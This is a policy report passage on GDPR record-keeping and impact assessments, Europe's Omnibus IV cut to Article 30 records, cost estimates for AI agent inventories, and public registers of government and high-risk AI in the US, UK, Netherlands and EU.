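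Customers outside the Netherlands can start from Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a template for public bodies that broadly follows the Irish authority's sample form. The template should save them time, but a customer could complete it from the vendor's description of the product. The Dutch assessors instead created test accounts, recorded what the software did and confronted the vendor with the results.

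### Buying power, publication and the regulator

The assessments gave the negotiators a list of specific defects and a way to check whether the vendor had fixed them. Whether it did so depended on other pressures, and the published reports are only enough to judge roughly how much each one contributed.

Buying power probably explains much of the result. Microsoft wrote that it made its Copilot commitments to enable SLM "to advise positively to its constituents". Computable reported that SURF was prepared to withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks. Sales to a whole sector depended on the outcome of the assessment. The furniture shop has no such influence over the company that runs its model, and can realistically only accept the terms or look for another supplier.

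Size alone was not enough, since the first negotiations with Google removed only two of ten high risks. Google made its commitments on the other eight after SURF and SIVON turned to the data protection authority. The University of Twente's *More information regarding the advice of the Dutch DPA* told students and staff that the authority's advice would play a part in further negotiations. On 7 March 2023 the authority asked the education ministry to give schools clarity before the next school year, and ten days later SURF and SIVON agreed a plan with Google for the remaining measures. The timing is consistent with Google responding to the prospect of enforcement, but the parties had already been negotiating for a long time.

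Google also had reason to take that prospect seriously. In July 2022, the Danish data protection authority banned the use of Google Workspace for Education and Chromebooks in a case concerning one municipality, Helsingør. Digital Futures for Children, a research centre at the London School of Economics, lists that decision beside the Dutch agreement.

The effect of publishing the assessments is harder to judge. Microsoft agreed to its 2018 improvement plan before the government published the assessment of Office, so publication did not trigger the agreement, although the company may have wanted a plan in place when the findings came out. For Copilot, private talks had produced no concrete commitments by the time the report and the negative advice were published, and Microsoft's letter came afterwards. Publicity may have prompted the letter, but the advice against using the product became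 public at the same time and may have mattered more.

Publication made the results useful to more people. The education ministry shared the findings about Google with other countries, and the Flemish education minister took a strong interest. De Ranitz wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the changes to Copilot would benefit all of Microsoft's commercial customers. Microsoft has since begun using the finished assessment as a selling point, with Kimmijser calling Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands to have undergone a full assessment. A vendor that expects to advertise a good result has a commercial reason to cooperate with the assessors.

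Some of the changes might have happened without the assessments. Their effect cannot be isolated because there is no comparison with a buyer of similar size that negotiated with the same vendors without an assessment. The work is also slow, and SURF's compliance team says that projects of 18 months are not unusual. For AI agents, the Dutch experience therefore supports having a large buyer test widely used products more than it supports requiring every small business to write its own assessment.

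### The same duty in two US agencies

The same duty can have very different results, even among large public bodies. The US E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that handles personal data. *PIA Requirements and Privacy Decision-Making in US Government Agencies* (Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, 2012) compares how two departments applied this requirement to radio-frequency identification (RFID), which lets a machine read a chip from a distance.

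The State Department wanted to put RFID chips in passports. Critics feared that strangers could read a traveller's details without the traveller noticing. The department paid little attention to this risk in its assessment. After security experts and members of the public objected, it added safeguards to the passport, including material in the cover that hinders reading while the passport is closed. The Department of Homeland Security, which planned to use RFID in documents for foreign visitors, examined the privacy questions much more thoroughly.

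Since both departments were subject to the same law, Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the explanation inside the organisations. Congress had given Homeland Security a privacy officer by statute, who had specialist staff and an outside advisory committee. According to the summary by Iwaya and colleagues, Bamberger and Mulligan recommend placing privacy experts with different skills in an agency's operational units, where they can influence decisions from below, and consider internal or external oversight critical. Without such support, an agency may treat the assessment as a formality that makes it look legitimate but changes its priorities as little as possible.

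Their explanation is plausible and fits the Dutch tax administration, where staff lacked the time to check the record's content, but it rests on only two agencies. Homeland Security was a new department under close scrutiny from Congress, which may have made it more careful regardless of where its privacy staff worked. Iwaya and colleagues judged the study's conclusions justified but did not rate its method as appropriate or its account of data collection as adequate.

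If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, the wording of a requirement to keep an agent inventory would matter less than who reads the entries and what that person can do about them. At the furniture shop, an employee who must fill in a field for "mailboxes the agent can read" may just copy the current setting. A colleague who understands access tokens and has the authority to delay the launch could ask why the agent needs any mailbox besides the one for refunds.

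### A measured effect of compulsory planning

Environmental law allows a large comparison, missing from data protection research, between organisations that had to plan and those that did not. Around 1990, several US states began requiring factories to examine their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it. Factories generally had to write the plan but not carry it out, so the duty was more like an impact assessment than a limit on emissions.

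Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared how their chemical releases changed in the 14 states that required plants to plan for pollution prevention and in the states that did not. She could do this because factories across the country already had to report their releases of listed chemicals each year to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to adopt measures to prevent pollution at its source. The effect faded after about six years.

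This is much stronger evidence than a survey of people who write assessments, because it concerns what the factories released and includes a comparison group. However, the factories reported their own releases, and a total in pounds does not show whether a plant replaced one chemical with a smaller amount of a more dangerous one. States that passed planning laws may also have pressed their factories to pollute less in other ways.

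The result may not carry over to personal data or AI agents. A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it, so the planners may have found savings that paid for the changes. Limiting an agent to one mailbox saves the furniture shop almost no money and may make the agent less useful. The factories also had to publish their results every year, and a plan may have had more effect because neighbours and journalists could see the totals. Article 35 of the GDPR does not require organisations to publish a comparable figure.

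Bennear could also use the register to measure an outcome in the same unit at every plant, starting before the planning laws took effect. A similar study of agent inventories would need an equivalent measure, such as the number of systems an agent can access with its tokens but does not need for any of its tasks. Researchers would have to start counting before the duty applied, both in organisations it would cover and in others it would not.

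## What record-keeping costs and why Europe has cut it back

The GDPR's record of processing was itself meant as a simplification. It replaced a system in which organisations reported their data processing to an authority. EU legislators had come to see that system as burdensome and not always useful. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to free most companies from much of the record as well. The European Commission expects this to save €66 million a year, but that estimate is based on very little evidence. An inventory of AI agents could cost an organisation far more than the Commission's figure implies, mainly because somebody has to keep it up to date.

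### Notification under the 1995 directive

Under Directive 95/46/EC, a controller had to notify the supervisory authority before it began processing. The notification contained nearly everything that now goes into an Article 30 record, except time limits for erasure. The authority kept a public register of these notifications, without the security descriptions. Countries could simplify the duty or waive it for processing that was unlikely to harm anyone, or for organisations with an independent data protection official who kept an internal register instead.

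The GDPR abolished general notification and the public register but kept most of the documentation requirements. It dropped notification because, according to Recital 89, the procedure caused administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital calls instead for procedures focused on high-risk processing, which is the thinking behind the impact assessment. It cites no study of notification's effects, but few people defended the old system. Even the European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Proposal for a data protection regulation* (2014), called the procedure burdensome and thought the reform struck the right balance.

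In the summary of its impact assessment, the European Commission (2012) estimated that the existing rules caused about €3 billion a year in unnecessary costs and administrative burdens. That figure was for fragmentation, because a company could face 27 different national laws. The Commission put the cost of notification itself at €130 million a year, roughly 4% of the €3 billion. In an internal review of the assessment, the European Commission (2012) asked for more evidence that fragmentation was a problem and a better explanation of why it mattered to citizens and businesses.

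The reform also brought new costs. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the Commission expected data protection officers to cost €320 million a year, more than twice its estimate for notification. The British Ministry of Justice considered it disproportionate to require an officer at every company with more than 250 permanent staff. The final GDPR dropped that rule and based the duty on what an organisation does with personal data.

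For AI agents, this history mainly counts against registers that require every organisation to file every entry with an authority. The authority has to receive and store the entries, and the organisation still has to write them. Recital 89 is weaker evidence against an internal inventory, because the legislators who abolished notification still required organisations to keep internal records.

### Why the exemption for small firms rarely applied

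Article 30(5) already exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, they lose the exemption if any one of three conditions applies: the processing is likely to result in a risk to people, it is not occasional, or it includes special categories of data or data about criminal convictions.

Almost no employer can use the exemption, because it covers only "occasional" processing and a monthly payroll is regular. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights organisations, reports that the Commission justified the reform by pointing out that 38% of small and medium-sized enterprises have employees and so cannot use the exemption. A sole trader who answers customers' emails every day would have trouble using it too. The furniture shop cannot use it because its payroll and its refund agent both process data regularly.

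In EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025), Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, acknowledged that the record-keeping exemption "did not always achieve its goal". EDRi objected to the Commission's remedy, arguing that it could have dealt with ordinary staff data separately, without also exempting companies whose main business is processing personal data on a large scale.

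### From 250 employees to 1,000

In May 2025 the Commission proposed to raise the limit to 750 employees and remove the condition about occasional processing. Companies under the limit would need a record only for processing likely to result in a high risk, the same test that triggers an impact assessment. The proposal was part of Omnibus IV, a package of changes to several EU laws. Most of the changes were for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

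In June 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed a text that goes further than the Commission's proposal by exempting organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff. But it also keeps more kinds of processing under the record-keeping duty than the Commission had proposed (Council of the EU, *Omnibus IV*, 2026).

| | Law in force | Commission's proposal, May 2025 | Text agreed in June 2026 |
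|---|---|---|---|
| Staff limit | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 750 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Limit on turnover or balance sheet | None | None | None |
| Processing that still needs a record | Any that is not occasional, is likely to result in a risk, or includes special categories of data or criminal records | Any that is likely to result in a high risk | Any that is likely to result in a high risk, and core activities that require a data protection officer |
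| Public authorities | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | A recital rules out the exemption |

The size limit in the new Article 30(5) is based only on staff numbers, so a software company with 900 employees and a turnover of €2 billion could qualify for the exemption. Summaries of the reform nevertheless often add a financial limit. Roccia, for example, describes the exemption as one for small mid-caps, which must have either a turnover of no more than €200 million or a balance sheet of no more than €172 million. These amounts come from the definition of a small mid-cap, which the agreed text adds to the GDPR for the provisions on codes of conduct and certification. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, had recommended using the definitions with financial criteria, but the legislators did not follow this advice.

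The authorities had more success when they asked the legislators to make clear that the exemption does not cover public authorities. Recital 8 of the agreed text now does so. The Dutch ministries and the tax administration, whatever their size, would still have to keep their records.

The condition about data protection officers also addresses EDRi's warning that some data brokers and advertising technology firms would have to appoint an officer but would not have to keep a record for that officer to consult. Under the agreed text, a company must keep a record of any core activity that involves regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of special categories of data or criminal records. A forty-person firm that sells profiles of millions of consumers must therefore still keep a record. Processing that only supports the main business, such as a manufacturer's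 payroll, does not need a record unless the risk is high.

In either case the duty applies only to the activity in question. A company with one high-risk system and fifty ordinary ones needs only one entry. This reduces the paperwork, but the record no longer covers everything the company does with personal data.

Parliament approved the regulation on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Aise's *Via libera del Parlamento alle "piccole imprese a media capitalizzazione"* (2026). Roccia had expected the package to enter into force over the summer, but the Council still had to adopt the text formally when Aise published its report on 28 November. The regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication in the EU's Official Journal, so it cannot do so before the second half of December. Until it takes effect, the limit of 250 and its three conditions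 apply.

Further changes may follow. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member governments had agreed a position on a separate package to simplify the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

### How many organisations would benefit

The European Commission estimated that about 38,000 companies would count as small mid-caps under its original limits. Its *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) counts companies by headcount alone, with roughly 31,000 at 250 to 499 staff and 18,000 at 500 to 1,499. Even if all 18,000 of the larger companies had fewer than 1,000 staff, the higher limit of 1,000 would cover at most about 49,000 companies. Some of those would still need a record because of what they do.

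Far more companies are below the old limit than between it and the new one. EDRi, citing Eurostat, says that over 99.9% of EU companies have fewer than 750 employees. Most were nominally exempt under the old rule but lost the exemption because their processing was not occasional. For them, removing the word "occasional" matters more than changing the employee limit. Taylor Wessing likewise suggests that the most significant change may be unrelated to an organisation's size.

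A company must decide whether its processing is high-risk before it can use the new exemption. EDRi argues that this may itself require something like a record, because the company has to map where its data go before it can judge the risk. EDRi also objects that the company does not have to write down why it considers the risk low, so an authority would have neither a record nor the company's reasoning to check.

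This circularity is a particular problem for AI agents. The furniture shop might honestly judge its refund agent to be low-risk from its declared permissions and write no entry, although the risk depends on the agent's effective permissions. If the shop had written the entry, whoever filled in the field for categories of data might have noticed that the agent can also read staff emails. Current law requires the shop to write the entry whatever it believes about the risk.

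### The estimate of €66 million

The Commission expects the change to Article 30 to save companies €66 million a year. According to EDRi, the Commission calculated this by assuming, without giving a source, that an organisation spends 30 minutes a year updating its record. EDRi also complains that it is unclear whether the figure covers one-off costs or outside legal advice, and that the Commission carried out no impact assessment.

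If an hour of staff time costs €40, to take an illustrative figure, thirty minutes costs €20, and saving €66 million would require 3.3 million organisations to stop updating their records. The 38,000 small mid-caps would account for only €760,000, a little over 1% of the total. A different hourly rate would change these numbers, but the mid-caps' share would remain tiny. If the thirty-minute assumption is right, nearly all the savings go to smaller firms, at about €20 each at this illustrative rate.

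Thirty minutes may be reasonable for a hairdresser with two employees, but it is hardly credible for a company with 800 staff, given that the Dutch tax administration, admittedly much larger, needed years to get its record in order. If each of the 38,000 mid-caps spent 40 hours a year on its record, this alone would cost about €61 million a year at the same hourly rate. EDRi's criticism of the estimate therefore does not necessarily help its case, because a more realistic time estimate could make the savings larger.

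Other factors reduce the savings. Companies save nothing if they continue keeping records voluntarily, as Taylor Wessing and Roccia expect many to do, or if they never kept them. EDRi believes many companies never did, and write a record only when an authority asks for it. Companies that stop keeping records will still spend some time deciding which of their activities are high-risk.

The amount is modest by the standards of the Commission's simplification programme. Omnibus IV as a whole was supposed to save €400 million a year, but the Commission has since lowered that estimate to €380 million, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The Commission estimated that its first such package, mainly on sustainability reporting and investment, would save €6.3 billion.

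None of these figures accounts for the benefits of keeping records. The agreed text requires the Commission to report within five years on how far the reform has reduced administrative burdens and on its effect on the competitiveness of small mid-caps. It does not specifically require the Commission to assess whether companies without records handle personal data any worse. Unless researchers collect that information separately, the review could confirm the savings without showing whether data protection has suffered.

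### Would companies behave differently without the duty?

The two European data protection bodies supported the reform in general. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, welcomed it as "targeted and limited in nature", since the other GDPR obligations remain. Talus called the record a useful tool but thought smaller companies should have more freedom to choose how they comply. In their joint opinion, however, the two bodies asked why the Commission had settled on 750 employees after first considering 500. According to Taylor Wessing, they also pointed out that very few organisations in some member states have as many as 750 employees. The legislators then set the limit higher than 750.

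AK Europa opposed the exemption, partly because it regards an overview of data processing as an essential step towards using AI sensibly and securely. EDRi argued that after a breach, an organisation without a record may take longer to work out which data the attacker could reach and whom it has to warn.

Roccia expects the reform to change "barely anything", and Taylor Wessing calls it "rather minimalist". EDRi opposes the reform but concedes that its practical effect may be very limited, because responsible companies need the same information to comply with other parts of the law. It expects the exemption to benefit mainly companies with weak accountability or opaque business models, which are the least likely to keep a record by choice.

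These positions are more compatible than they look. If careful companies continue to keep records and careless ones stop, the average effect will be small and the harm will fall on the customers of a minority of companies. But this argument assumes that careless companies kept useful records while they were required to, and the inspections in Ireland and the Netherlands give reason to doubt that. Losing vague entries written under threat of a fine may do little harm. On the available evidence, the reform probably reduces protection less than its opponents fear and saves less money than the Commission hopes.

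### What an inventory of 1,000 agents might cost

An agent inventory has a different cost structure from a record of processing, because an agent's tools and permissions can change much more often than the purposes of a payroll system. A simple calculation with invented inputs illustrates the effect.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents. An employee needs one hour to write each agent's inventory entry. Each agent then changes once a month, and each change takes 15 minutes to record. In the first year, the company spends 1,000 hours on new entries and 3,000 hours on updates. The total of 4,000 hours is the work of two and a half full-time employees, at 1,600 working hours a year each. At €50 an hour, it costs €200,000, or €200 per agent.

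Updates make up three quarters of the total in the first year and nearly all of it afterwards. Keeping each agent's entry current takes three hours a year, six times what the Commission reportedly assumed for an organisation's entire record of processing. The following table varies one or two inputs at a time.

| Scenario | Hours for new entries | Hours for updates | Total in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
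| Starting assumptions | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| A new entry takes two hours | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Each agent changes every week | 1,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| The company updates each entry once a year | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Software halves the time for a new entry | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Software cuts each update to five minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Software does both | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

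The number of updates affects the total cost most. Doubling the time for a new entry adds a quarter to the total, while going from monthly changes to weekly ones more than triples it. A company can make the cost look very low by updating its inventory once a year, but many entries would then be wrong for most of that year. A cost estimate for an agent inventory is therefore of little use unless it includes a deadline for correcting entries after a change.

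Fewer, broader entries would take less time to write but no less time to update. If the company grouped its agents into 100 entries of ten agents each, it would spend 100 hours writing them instead of 1,000. But each entry would change ten times a month, so the updates would still take 3,000 hours. The company would save much more time only if it described each group so vaguely that most changes no longer affected the entry, as some organisations did with their Article 30 records.

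Automatic filling, where software copies tools and permissions into the entry, would save 2,500 of the 4,000 hours if it worked as well as the last row assumes. The table leaves out the price of the software and the time needed to find unreported agents. It also assumes that an employee still spends five minutes on every update. Removing those five minutes would save another 1,000 hours, but then employees might not ask whether the refund agent needs its new tool for changing bank details, and the company might never act on the inventory even if it were accurate.

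The company could also update only the riskier entries every month. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 agents just read public web pages or product manuals and cannot send anything outside the company. If each of these needs one 15-minute check a year and the other 200 keep their monthly updates, the total falls to 1,800 hours without any software. A limit based on access would suit agents better than one based on staff numbers, since a company with 40 employees can run 1,000 agents as easily as a company with 4,000. To sort its agents, however, the company has to know what each can actually reach, and an agent with an overly broad token could easily be wrongly counted among the 800.

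## Public registers of government and high-risk AI

Several governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, and the European Union is setting up a database of high-risk ones. The entries mostly describe what a system is for and who is responsible for it. None of these registers has a field for the tools a system can call. Auditors in the United States and the Netherlands have also found many systems missing. American agencies stopped or paused some listed systems in 2026, but under a separate rule that required them to add safeguards by a fixed date or discontinue the systems.

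| Register | Who files | What an entry holds | Binding? | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies | Purpose, expected benefits, outputs, vendor, stage of development, use of personal information; more for high-impact systems | Yes, by statute | 3,611 for 2025 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and arm's-length bodies | A plain summary for the public and a detailed part for experts | Yes, by government policy | 125 in 2026 |
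| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies at all levels | Purpose, legal basis, data, human oversight, any impact assessments | No general legal duty | Several hundred at the end of 2024 |
| EU AI Act database | Providers of AI for certain listed uses, and public authorities that use it | Provider, intended purpose, short account of the inputs and operating logic | Yes, by regulation | No meaningful count before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 |

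### What American agencies have to list

The American inventories began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Each year, agencies report their AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them, and publish whatever is not sensitive. Each entry describes a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency uses AI, so one entry may cover several models or programs.

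OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 general fields, and nine more on risk management for deployed high-impact systems. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. One general field covers the data used to train or evaluate the model, not the data the system reads when it runs. If the furniture shop filled in this form for its refund agent, it would have to describe training data that only the model's developer knows about, but it could leave out the mailbox the agent reads.

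Agencies can also report twenty common uses collectively, unless a particular use is high-impact. These include sorting incoming email, generating code and booking travel. Agencies therefore don't have to describe every copy of a standard product, but an agent with access to a whole department's mail could appear in the inventory only as a line about prioritising emails.

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 individual entries from 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818 of these systems, about half the total.

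The reported growth varies by source and partly reflects a change in what was counted. Government Executive reported an increase of 105% from 1,757 entries in 2024, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%, which implies a starting figure of roughly 2,130. The government's chief information officer had announced "more than 1,700" uses in January 2025 in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), so agencies probably added to the 2024 list after that. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but it told FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, that its actual use of AI had not changed much. It had started to include research projects that it previously left out (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

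Even an imperfect list is useful. Government Executive found 25 mentions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. Officials carrying out such an order could start with the vendor field instead of asking every office, although they would miss any unlisted use.

### Audits of the American inventories

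In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official requirements. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and three had reported none. Only five of the twenty had given complete information for every entry. The other fifteen had missing or inaccurate data, such as entries with no stage of development, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

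GAO recommended that all fifteen agencies correct their inventories. By mid-2024 it had not closed any of these recommendations. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had each sent in a newer inventory, but GAO still found gaps. The Department of Transportation had followed the previous year's instructions. GAO later testified to Congress that Veterans Affairs had still not carried out the recommendation.

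Checking entries against a list of required fields will reveal blanks but may miss a system that has no entry. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also looked for missing systems. The IRS's internal inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no status or stage of development.

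The inventory entirely left out several tools that gather online information for criminal investigations, as well as the AI, including biometric technology, that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me's service used AI. The officials responsible for the missing entries knew about the IRS's rules on AI but did not realise that they applied to contractors' software. In May 2025 the procurement office had not yet checked its existing contracts for AI. A company that asks its departments which agents they run could easily get an incomplete answer too, because a supplier can add an agent to a product the company already uses.

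Other entries arrived very late. IRS policy requires staff to submit a new use as soon as managers approve resources for it. But the agency began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats, and it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Another 43 uses that had begun before August 2022 entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Changing definitions of AI and the time it took to explain the rules to staff caused some of the delays.

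GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what should count as one entry. A model was built to select tax returns for research audits, but two other units also used it to select returns to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry because they had similar goals. GAO wanted separate entries because the model now affected different taxpayers and might carry different risks. The same problem would arise if the furniture shop's refund agent also started to handle complaints from the shop's own staff.

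The IRS introduced quality reviews of its entries in 2024 but suspended them early in 2025, after staff cuts. Officials said they would rather receive a partial entry than none. That is reasonable if the aim is to discover systems, but someone still has to complete the entry later.

In December 2024, the public inventory listed 49 IRS uses of AI, while the internal inventory that auditors saw listed 107. The rules allow agencies to withhold sensitive uses and certain research, so the difference is not necessarily a violation, but it limits what journalists and taxpayers can learn from the public list.

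The Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, although the requirement dates back to 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on AI in small business programmes, says that the agency's officials could not determine why, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. In 2024 the agency had an internal list of 21 AI uses. FedScoop reported that by March 2025 the agency had stopped, paused or never deployed each of them. The pause followed new executive orders.

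Brookings counted 41 agencies with entries in 2025, up from 21 in 2023, and OMB has clarified its instructions. But more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information on how agencies were managing the risks. Some agencies don't give their entries permanent identifiers, so a researcher may be unable to tell whether an agency dropped a system or renamed it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

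### Withdrawn and relabelled systems

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact systems. The safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring for harm and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to discontinue any system that did not comply, unless they granted a waiver.

The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Veterans Affairs filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed systems and either retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, though its spokesperson said that it had not decommissioned any use.

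These changes are the best evidence from the four registers that organisations acted differently. The deadline probably did more than the inventory to cause them, because it gave agencies a reason to act. The inventory identified the systems that the deadline covered, and reporters could compare successive versions of it. Readers cannot confirm from the inventory that an agency switched off a system it now lists as "pre-deployment".

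Agencies could also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system was not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law enforcement systems at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

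Some of the new labels may be correct. The 2025 test was narrower than the 2024 test, which also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome, and 85% of the matched systems that were in the riskier category in 2024 stayed there. But it is hard to judge how much an official relied on a program's recommendation, and the agency making that judgment has less work to do if it decides the official relied on it very little. A law that required inventories only for high-risk agents would give companies the same incentive.

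Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late, and filled in most of the missing risk information. It had also retired the "Hurricane Score", which immigration officials had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while awaiting a decision on their case. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter, who guessed that the tool had not helped as officials intended. The department may equally have wanted to avoid the new safeguards or the criticism.

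Other changes made the inventory less informative. The department deleted its entry for an assistant that helped airport security staff with customers' questions, without giving a reason. It also lowered the risk label of an identity tool for travellers and erased its description of the tool's safeguards. The revised inventory listed a translation system for immigration officers as deployed since June 2025, although the January 2026 version had listed it as not yet in use.

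Particular entries have rarely led to a question or a correction. After GAO pointed out the missing ID.me systems, the IRS began adding two entries and agreed to put such systems through its oversight process. The investigators planned to add seven more. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked the Small Business Administration why it had not reported AI that its officials had already mentioned in public, according to ExecutiveGov. In both cases, someone learned about the AI elsewhere and then noticed it was missing from the register. No withdrawal described here is known to have begun with a member of the public reading an entry and objecting.

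### The British and Dutch registers

The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and more detail for experts. The standard is now mandatory for central government, though by policy rather than statute. It focuses on tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, so the British total cannot be compared with the American one, which includes office software, research projects and plans.

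Departments were slow to publish records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 had appeared by January 2025. There were 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had by then met a commitment to publish a record for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by March 2025. The commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and a department could meet it without publishing records for tools it had failed to identify.

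The article argues that earlier disclosure might have reduced the harm from systems such as the algorithm that estimated British exam grades in 2020. That is plausible for a system that experts could have tested in advance. The students did not need a register to learn about the algorithm, because they received its results. A record would matter more for a system whose effects people cannot see, such as one that selects benefit claims for investigation.

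The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies can list both AI and simple rule-based algorithms in it, and an entry can refer to a data protection impact assessment. For its 2024 report *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out. They named 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the register.

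Some of the 433 were experiments, which organisations had less reason to publish, so the figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Even so, a citizen who relied on the register in 2024 would have missed most of the AI in central government. The Court's method would also work for an agent inventory if the auditor could get a separate list of agents, for example from the access tokens a company has issued.

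### The EU database after the 2026 amendments

The EU database comes from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 49 covers high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. A system's provider, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must register it before putting it on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must register too. Most of the database will be public, but entries on law enforcement and migration go into a section that only certain authorities can read, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

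A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The original act still required the provider to register such a system. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed removing this duty in November 2025. Parliament and the Council kept a registration requirement in their May 2026 agreement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but is meant to make registration simpler and cheaper.

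This matters because the American agencies' new labels would have been much harder to notice if systems had been removed from the list once an agency judged them less risky. With a database entry, an authority or a journalist can at least ask why a company considers its recruitment software harmless.

The amendments also postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The earlier date applies to the database, because the duty to register in Article 49 covers the uses in Annex III. A count of entries before then would be little evidence of whether companies comply.

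Most AI agents will never need an entry in the database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act has no legal category for agents. The act's requirements depend on what an agent is used for, what actions it takes and whose rights it affects. The paper's survey of common agents suggests which ones the database will cover.

| Type of agent | Typical actions | High-risk, and so in the database? |
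|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, answers questions, pays refunds | No, unless it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks job applications | Yes |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Generally not |
| Finance | Reads invoices and triggers payments | Only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Sales | Drafts messages and updates customer records | Generally not |

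The furniture shop's refund agent is therefore outside the database, even if it can read staff emails about sick leave. So is a coding agent that can delete a company's production systems. The list in Annex III reflects the importance of the decisions that AI may influence, but an agent with no part in such decisions can still do a lot of damage through its tools.

Even for a recruitment agent, the database would not work as an inventory of deployed agents, because the provider registers the product once and private companies that use it do not register. If a thousand employers bought the same agent, the database would still have one entry for it. One employer might connect the agent to a single mailbox and another to its entire personnel system, and the provider would not necessarily know.

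A register entry does not limit what an agent does when it runs. Suppose a company's refund agent asks a payment provider to change a customer's bank details. The provider's server does not check the register, so the change goes through if the agent's access token allows it, even if the public entry lists refunds as the agent's only task. An authority could later compare the entry with the runtime log and penalise the company, but by then someone may have lost money.

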